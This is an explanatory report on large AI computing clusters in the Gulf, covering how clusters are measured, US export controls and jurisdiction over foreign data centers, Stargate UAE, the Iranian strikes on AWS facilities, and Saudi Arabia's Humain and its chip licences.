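# AI Computing Clusters in the Gulf and the Reach of Western Export Controls and AI Laws

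## What a training cluster needs and how a state can reach one abroad

An AI computing cluster is a large set of specialised chips linked to work on one job, such as training a language model. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States has about 54% of the world's computing capacity. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are building some of the largest clusters elsewhere, mostly with American chips and American partners. Western governments want some say over how those clusters are used, partly because the strongest models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and partly because a company that cannot buy American chips might rent them abroad instead. But a state's laws normally bind only people inside its borders, so Western governments have to influence clusters in the Gulf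 indirectly.

### The parts of a cluster

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and storage. To train one model, engineers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every step, so a single slow connection delays all the chips. A training cluster therefore needs a very fast internal network, and ten thousand chips in one hall are more useful for training than ten thousand scattered over ten cities.

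A training cluster also needs electricity, which determines where companies build, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI. The explainer also estimates that the computing used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. Nearly all of the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, and dense racks of new chips need liquid cooling. In its breakdown of site costs, Epoch AI adds 7–10% to construction for liquid cooling and lists servers, network equipment, substations and water separately. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

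A cluster also needs people to replace failed parts, keep the network running and schedule customers' jobs. The staff is small relative to the money involved, but it matters for the legal question because whoever employs these people can usually cut a customer off.

### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large training run occupies much of a cluster for weeks or months and produces a set of files containing the weights. Anyone with a copy of those files can run the model on far fewer chips than training required. Running a model, called inference, means computing an answer to each request. Operators can easily split this work between sites or move it from one country to another.

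Training is the easier target for regulators because it happens in one place over a stretch of time and uses a lot of power. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from using more computing for each answer. The same chips can do all of this work. A data center that its owners present as a place for serving customers could be used to train a model next month, and satellite pictures of the roof would not show the change.

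### How to measure one

Press releases give the size of a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes draw, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A company may be quoting either IT power, which Epoch AI defines as the power available to servers, network equipment and storage, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, and average consumption is typically only 60–80% of capacity. Two announced "gigawatt" campuses are therefore comparable only if both figures measure the same thing.

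To get from chips to power, Epoch AI multiplies four numbers:

Power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

Nvidia rates the H100, a widely used AI chip, at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 MW. Multiplying by an overhead factor of 1.82, which covers the other hardware in and between the servers, gives about 127 MW of IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, the site needs about 153 MW.

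Power is a poor guide to computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore measure capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by comparing how many 8-bit operations chips can perform per second, and by its count customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, at a capital cost of $9 billion. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or four and a half times the computing capacity for less than twice the power.

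Laws usually measure a model's size by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, used to train it. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s, a small cluster by current standards, reach the threshold in about a month.

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. In November 2026 the US set a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing that foreign data centers supply to Chinese and certain other companies. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips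 Abroad*, 2026). By the formula above, 750 H100s need just under one megawatt of IT power. A tenant that small could easily go unnoticed on a campus of several hundred megawatts.

### Four things that "sovereign compute" can mean

Governments often call a new cluster "sovereign". The word can refer to where the cluster is, who owns it, who operates it or who uses it. If a Gulf ministry paid for the building and the chips, hired an American company to run them, and rented the capacity to a business in Asia, the cluster would be sovereign by location and ownership but not by operation or use.

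*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, proposes three levels of sovereignty: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. The chip supplier matters because a country can own every machine within its borders and still need a foreign government's permission for the next delivery. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise describes states that seek sovereignty in some layers of AI while staying dependent in others. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and finds that they increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign firms.

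Location is the easiest of the four to identify, and it probably gets too much weight. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that a law can require data to stay in the country while a foreign firm still has access to it and manages it. The paper also notes that a state can seek sovereignty over training a model, running it, or both, and that a model trained under national control can later pick up foreign dependencies through updates and outside services. The user is the hardest to identify. Epoch AI lists the chip owner and user separately for each site, and it marks the user as speculative even for Google's own data center in Omaha.

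### On what grounds a state can claim authority abroad

International law recognizes several grounds for a state's jurisdiction, and territory is the strongest. The host state can inspect the site and, if necessary, cut the power or send the police. Richardson and colleagues, following a standard restatement of American foreign relations law, also include conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside a state's territory. Similarly, a government sets conditions for any product sold on its market, wherever it was made.

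The second ground is nationality, which allows a state to give orders to its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. This makes a data center's operator what Richardson and colleagues call a jurisdictional hook. They reviewed 775 data center projects outside the US to estimate how often such hooks exist. The US and China already have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. Those laws rest partly on nationality and partly on the protective principle, under which a state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security.

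Export controls fit this list less neatly. The US claims authority over an object because of where it, or the technology behind it, came from, even when the seller, the buyer and the place are all foreign.

Several governments can have a valid legal claim to the same building without controlling it. Whether any of them gets its way depends, as Richardson and colleagues stress, on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Under *Part 734* of the American export rules, US officials may conduct checks abroad, but they are to act consistently with the host's laws "to the extent possible". Obeying American rules does not excuse a company from obeying the host's, or the other way round, so an operator has no safe option when the two governments disagree.

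### The machinery of American export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR". Everything in the United States qualifies, as does everything of American origin, wherever it is now. Foreign goods also qualify if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. That share is 25% of the value for most destinations and 10% for a few under heavy sanctions, and for some sensitive items any amount counts. Software and technology published without restriction fall outside the rules.

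An item can be subject to the EAR and still move without a licence. Other parts of the regulations determine whether a transaction needs one. A licence is a permission that BIS grants on application and can tie to conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations, so a company that meets its terms does not have to apply.

Even if a chip's original export was permitted, sending it on to another country (a re-export) or changing its user or use within the same country (an in-country transfer) can require a new licence. Software keys are subject to the same licence requirements as the hardware or software they unlock, so if BIS later restricts a customer, the supplier may need a licence to renew a key for machines delivered years earlier.

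Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on where it is going. BIS places close partners in group A:5 and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, in group D:5, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement for advanced AI chips covers groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and some countries that BIS names individually. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the UAE as one of the individually named countries, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties. The US already required licences for most of the Middle East in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

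Whether a chip sale needs a licence also depends on the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence for advanced chips even if the company itself is located elsewhere, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance of May 31, 2026. Foreign companies and organisations on the Entity List also need a licence for items subject to the EAR. The list used to cover only those it named. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended the extension after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension was set to end on November 9, 2026 unless BIS prolonged it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The list gives the US some leverage even over companies it cannot give orders to, because a data center business added to it may have trouble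 buying its next generation of chips.

American firms design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and a chip can travel from there to the Gulf without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to such chips. It makes a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR if specified American technology or software directly produced it, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. The destination, use or recipient must also fall within the rule's scope. Several versions of the rule cover different products and targets, but all base US jurisdiction on the role of American technology in making the chip or the equipment that produced it.

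### One imagined model, step by step

Suppose a software company in a third country, outside the Gulf and not under an American embargo, wants its own model. It rents part of a cluster in a Gulf state. A local firm owns the site, an American cloud company operates it, and the chips are American-designed and made in Taiwan.

A cluster in the Gulf first needs imported chips. The US claims jurisdiction over them under the foreign direct product rule and can refuse the export licence or attach conditions, for example on site security or on who may use the cluster. Taiwan could also claim authority because the chips leave from its territory. Once the chips are in place, the Gulf state has the strongest position, because it issues the permits, supplies the power and can stop anyone from removing the hardware.

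The customer now sends its data over the network and training begins. It never takes possession of a chip. The Gulf state still has jurisdiction because the data center is on its territory. The customer's home state can regulate its own company, for instance by forbidding it to send certain data abroad. The US can give orders to the operator, as an American company, but would lose that power if the local firm ran the site itself. It is less clear whether the US could then claim jurisdiction through the chips. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence when a data center supplies large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries, even if it starts doing so only after the chips have arrived. Lawyers at WilmerHale,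 in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubt that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it. Our customer is not from such a country, so the rule would matter only if the customer were training the model for somebody who is.

When training ends after a few months, the weights are stored in the Gulf, under the Gulf state's authority, but they belong to the customer, a company that answers to its home government. The US could then claim authority over the weights only by treating a model trained on American chips as a product of American technology. It wrote that principle into its rules in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. If the customer publishes the weights, copies spread and no state can recall them. If the customer takes the weights home and runs the model on its own servers, the Gulf state and the American operator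 are no longer involved, and the home state gains the territorial claim it lacked during training.

Finally, the company offers the model to users in Europe. The European Union had no part in the earlier steps, but it can now set conditions because the model is being sold in its market.

A government can therefore reach a foreign cluster at five points:

- A state whose technology went into the chips can refuse or condition their delivery, and has a weaker hold on them once they are running.
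- A state can treat the trained model as a controlled item, although the weights are only files and can cross a border in the time a download takes.
- A state can restrict remote use by making suppliers and data centers answer for who rents the chips, provided that somebody can find out who the real customer is.
- The operator's home state can order it to keep records, report on customers or cut them off, wherever the site stands.
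- A state or bloc with a market that the developer wants can set terms for selling the model there, but it has little to threaten a developer with who sells elsewhere.

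## The UAE: Stargate UAE and the five-gigawatt campus

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest of the Gulf projects. President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled it on May 15, 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. The plan was for 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus would be the largest AI campus outside the United States and would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. The release does not specify whether the 5 GW is IT power or facility power. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) estimates that at full load the campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now.

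A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that forms the first phase of the campus. It was the first site abroad for Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. Press reports often confuse the cluster with the campus, so a price or opening date they give may refer to either one.

### Who builds, operates and supplies

*Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the official launch text on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, describes the division of labor. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and its security. The text gives no particular task to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and the national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises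 AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, handles the actual construction.

"Operate" could mean running the computers or running the building that houses them. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said at the unveiling that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services from them. But Khazna has its own operations team of more than 230 people for its 30 or so existing sites, and its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, insisted that nobody else runs them, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Jasmin was talking about Khazna's data centers in general. At Stargate UAE, Khazna will most likely run the power and cooling while OpenAI and Oracle run the computing. In that case the American companies could cut off a customer,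 but an Emirati company would still control the site's power and cooling.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described the cluster at its launch as sovereign infrastructure. It is sovereign in location and probably in ownership, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Its use is much less sovereign, because Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user and the Commerce Department said that computing on the campus was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. An Emirati ministry would presumably use the machines as a customer of one of those companies.

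### What each side gets

The UAE mainly gets chips from the deal. Reuters reports that in return for Nvidia's processors and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Critics worried that chips and know-how would reach China through the UAE anyway.

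Accounts differ on what the public would get. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE's entire population would receive subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promises only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean much less.

The UAE will fund data centers in the United States, though accounts of the terms again differ. The White House says the UAE will "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Axios reports that the UAE will put a dollar into American AI infrastructure for every dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi campus. A source told Axios that the new investments, made through G42, could total $20 billion, with $8–10 billion on each side.

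These are very different commitments. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. At that price, matching all 5 GW of the campus would mean backing roughly $190 billion of American data centers. The $8–10 billion in the Axios report is closer to the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 MW alone. It would also be hard to show that the UAE had broken its promise, because the White House fact sheet doesn't specify a deadline or how large a stake the UAE must take in an American data center for it to count.

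Some Emirati spending in the US is publicly known. Core42, G42's cloud business, is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is unclear whether shares in a company that builds data centers would count as matching.

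The campus gives the American companies a base for serving other countries. According to the Commerce Department, almost half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, and shorter distances mean quicker responses. OpenAI also gets to use a large cluster of chips it probably doesn't own. It has used the relationship to look for customers and capital. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi to sign agreements with the state oil company, the investment fund Mubadala and a government department, while OpenAI was reportedly asking MGX and other Emirati funds to anchor a $30 billion financing round (The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*).

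Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said in January 2026 that Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion, up from an initial forecast of around $20 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", while Reuters applies it to the 1 GW cluster. Reuters is almost certainly right. Thirty billion dollars for 5 GW would be $6 billion per gigawatt, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate, and could make sense only if it excluded the chips. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the official launch text breaks down who pays for what.

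### Promises and construction

The partners said in May 2025 that the first 200 MW would go live in 2026. Epoch AI dates the first clearing of land to June 9, 2025. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, one of G42's backers, said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By then more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

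Nothing had opened by the end of the third quarter. In August, Jasmin said that workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and put equipment on the roofs within about a year of the announcement, and that installation was under way inside. Khazna still expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, though customers may still have to install and connect chips after the handover before the cluster works. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE's ambassador in Washington had said in May that the first batch of chips had arrived.

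Some officials promised more than the builders did. In June 2026 they spoke of a first phase of 500 MW before the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)), and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives the same figure. This is hard to believe, because Khazna had almost 370 MW under construction or commissioning across the whole country in August.

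Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, 2026, still shows no operating capacity. It projects 200 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100-equivalents for December 2026, then the full gigawatt and about 2 million H100-equivalents for early 2028. That would be about eight times the computing capacity on five times the power, so Epoch AI must be assuming that the later buildings get newer chips. Chip supply may be a constraint. The page cites reported export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year.

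Epoch AI bases these dates on satellite images, company statements and the availability of chips, but its latest image of the site, from November 16, 2025, shows only the first two buildings partly built and no clear sign of any others. Epoch AI estimated the December 2026 date by comparing these buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster. The Ajman project then slipped by more than a year, to December 2026, and Epoch AI guessed that both would be ready at about the same time.

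The December estimate therefore rests on a year-old picture and a comparison with a project that was itself late, but it fits with other accounts. Khazna gives the same year, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. The Gulf's data center association expects the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to an industry report cited in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced an opening.

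The completion date for the full gigawatt is less certain. Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that work on eight more 100 MW buildings started in December 2025 and that each takes a year and a half, as the first two did. That would finish the cluster by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI then allows for staggered starts, as at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, and its median estimate is January 2028. The industry report gives a faster target of 250 MW per quarter once the first phase is running, which would complete the gigawatt in late 2027.

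But the same industry report counts only 416.5 MW under construction in the UAE by all companies. Excluding the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, that leaves 216.5 MW, while the cluster's other eight buildings need 800 MW. The count may leave out early-stage projects. If it doesn't, and work on the eight buildings had not started by autumn 2026, they would be ready by spring 2028 only if work on all of them started at once and took 18 months. G42 said in October 2025 that the full cluster would take three years, which points to late 2028 and seems the better guess. According to The National, the other 4 GW of the campus are still only planned.

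### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company, reported that objects had struck one of its data centers in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the power, including the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later said the attacks had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged a third, in Bahrain, when a drone landed nearby. Water from the firefighting did further damage.

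Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Accidents rarely disable two zones at once, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this system failed in the UAE because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at the same time. In Bahrain, AWS began telling customers to move their work elsewhere after the first zone was hit in March. Most had done so by April, when the region lost a second zone and went offline entirely.

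On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised no date for restoring service in either country. The outages had also affected some banking operations (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

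These were ordinary cloud data centers, and the attacks do not seem to have affected any large AI cluster. Khazna says all of its own sites kept running. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the strike in Bahrain by claiming that Amazon's data center there had helped provide intelligence to the American military. If that was the real reason, having an American operator, which gives Washington some control over a foreign data center, also makes the data center a target.

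In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, which involves several American companies, as a potential target. The video included a map that purported to show the site's location, which was not then public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. In late November, with the fighting paused but the conflict unresolved, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened US-linked data centers across the region if Trump ordered new strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

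### The revised plan

Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Reuters reported on September 11, 2026, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Four of them said that a network of data centers around the country would probably replace the single 5 GW campus. Officials were also considering:

- underground halls, and sites inside the mountains of the north and northeast for the most sensitive data, such as the military's
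- interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling

The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection against air attack. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates. Buried halls would presumably also be harder for outsiders to monitor by satellite.

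G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that the specifics were under continuous review to meet the security and resilience standards for critical infrastructure of this size. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither company confirmed or denied the dispersal. The ambassador had been more open in May, when he said the UAE was reviewing its data centers and would "harden what needs hardening".

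### Is the Gulf now a poor place for such clusters?

Gulf states had long promoted themselves to investors as safe havens, and Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for them. Training clusters are hard to defend, and Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will represent $7.6 billion. Both are near an air base that Iran has already attacked. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the risk "has now been evidenced" and that it is fair to debate whether a site's exposure to attack should affect its access to chips.

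Other businesses have become more cautious. ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips to the Abu Dhabi oil conference that Altman attended in November, citing security. The Gulf's data center association found that the region added little new capacity in 2026, partly because of the conflict.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees no reason for the war to stop construction, and notes that Ukraine has expanded its computing infrastructure under fire. Khazna says the war caused no delays because it had bought its equipment and moved it to the site before the fighting started. Customers have already taken all the capacity it is building. The property company JLL, cited by EnterpriseAM, counts 2.2 GW of data centers under construction in the Middle East and another 12 GW in planning, compared with about 1 GW in operation. As for Rezaei's prediction of a crash worse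 than 1929, Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that Iran has offered no evidence it could do damage on that scale, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks, and that most of America's AI industry is elsewhere. Experts who spoke to CNN were also doubtful, but thought strikes could cost the Gulf states themselves a great deal (IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*).

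The comparison with Ukraine is limited because Ukraine has to build at home, while OpenAI can put its next cluster in Texas. The construction figures also offer limited reassurance, because many of these projects and leases probably date from before the war. Whether companies commit to the later phases of the campus will be a better test, but there is little evidence so far.

How bad the risk is depends on who is using the cluster. If a missile interrupts a training run, the developer loses hardware and time but can resume elsewhere if it kept a copy of the weights abroad. A large cloud company can likewise move its customers to another region, as AWS mostly did. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a state that runs public services or banking systems on its own machines has no such fallback. One remedy is a "digital embassy", a data center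 abroad that remains under the state's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since 2019, but no Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. The war is therefore a bigger problem for the UAE than for OpenAI, because the UAE hopes to build sovereign compute, meaning machines that it both controls and depends on.

Spreading the campus out would lower the risk but cost more, because each new site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, as The National points out. Ordinary protection is fairly cheap. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million, and that advanced security adds up to 5% of construction costs. Those sums would hardly cover missile interceptors, which the state would probably have to provide.

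A scattered network would still work well for running models for customers in the region, which is much of what the partners said the campus was for. It would be worse for training, which needs chips close together. Under the revised plan Reuters describes, the only large block of chips in one place would be Stargate UAE's one gigawatt, on a site Iran has already marked on a map.

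## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: Humain and QAI

Saudi Arabia plans to build even more than the UAE, but the licence it got from the United States in November 2025 covers only enough chips for about one 100 MW data center. The builder is Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owned Humain until November 1, 2026, when the state oil company Aramco took 49%. The deal came with SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) for future investments, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Qatar's state AI company, QAI, is only a year old, but in November 2026 the US agreed to let far more chips into Qatar than it had licensed for Humain.

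### Humain's targets and suppliers

Humain wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, which would put it third behind the US and China (Kahn, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, 2025). In August 2025 it planned to add 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 (Capacity Media, *Humain plans to use US chips in new Saudi Arabia AI data*, 2025). By October 2026 the plan was 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) gives a target of 1.7 GW for 2027.

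Nvidia is Humain's main supplier. In May 2025 the two companies announced up to 500 MW of data center capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. That November, when the crown prince visited Washington, Humain raised the figure to 600,000 Nvidia chips. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that these were for data centers in both Saudi Arabia and the US. Only the chips sent to Saudi Arabia need export licences, and their number could be well below 600,000. Semafor reported that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years.

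Humain announced two other large projects the same week. It would work with Amazon and Nvidia to put 150,000 chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, and build a 500 MW data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The data center would be xAI's first site outside the US, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025).

Humain also buys from Nvidia's competitors. It has a $10 billion agreement with AMD for 500 MW, a joint venture with AMD and Cisco for up to 1 GW by 2030, and a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 MW. This gives it some protection against shortages and high prices at Nvidia, but none against US export controls, because AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approvals, as EnterpriseAM notes.

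Together, these announcements come to more than 2 GW, although some probably overlap. Nvidia would supply the xAI site, for example, so Humain may be counting those chips twice.

### The licence for 35,000 chips

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product (US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Because the limit is on computing power, Humain could presumably buy more than 35,000 weaker chips.

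Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100 MW data center. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 500,000 chips, and at that rate 35,000 would fill 70 MW. By either estimate, the licence covers only 2–3% of the capacity Humain wants by 2030.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the underlying agreements with the two countries include terms to stop technology from reaching hostile states, but they would not describe the conditions on the chips (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). Soliman, who favors the sales, argued in January 2026 that the US should publish the requirements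 and set a timeline for deliveries, since a chip loses much of its value if it arrives a year late. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Humain is complying, or which customers it has to turn away.

Humain may soon need a bigger licence. On October 22, 2026, it announced an 84 MW project with Nvidia, with about 27,000 chips in two phases:

- 14 MW, or about 6,000 chips of the current Blackwell generation, from the fourth quarter of 2026
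- 70 MW, or about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027, with 50 MW of this for an American client that Humain has not named

That is fewer than 35,000 chips, but the newer ones are more powerful. If each Vera Rubin chip counts as 1.4 GB300s or more, the project alone would exceed the licence, unless the American client gets its own licence. The Vera Rubin phase still depends on final agreements.

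### What Humain has running

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, and some government services were reportedly using them. Around the start of September 2026, it launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) says the service already had government and business users. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that AMD systems also went live. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

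Humain does not seem to have published the size of any of this. The next steps are small, which suggests the total so far is tens of megawatts at most. One is the 14 MW phase with Nvidia, and another is a state loan of up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million), signed in November 2026, for chips with an IT load of about 25 MW. At the price per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, 25 MW would cost about $950 million including the building, so Humain will need other funding too.

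Humain's first large data centers are probably late. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW. Humain's cloud must be running somewhere, but the company does not appear to have confirmed that either site opened on schedule or reached that capacity.

There is even less sign of the xAI project. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in 2026, shortly before Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access*. In *SpaceX*, Heffernan (2026) places all 1.4 GW of SpaceX's computing capacity in the Memphis area and expects growth there too. This is fairly weak evidence because Heffernan is a market commentator, but it fits with the lack of news from Saudi Arabia.

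Work has started on one other big site, at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt are building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus there, and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for half of that 100 MW. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 as the opening date, while Nebius expects its capacity in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. The site would be sovereign mostly by location, since DataVolt would own and operate it and Nebius would install its own computers.

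The table compares the plans with what the US had licensed and what had arrived by early December 2026. A dash means no figure or confirmation seems to be public.

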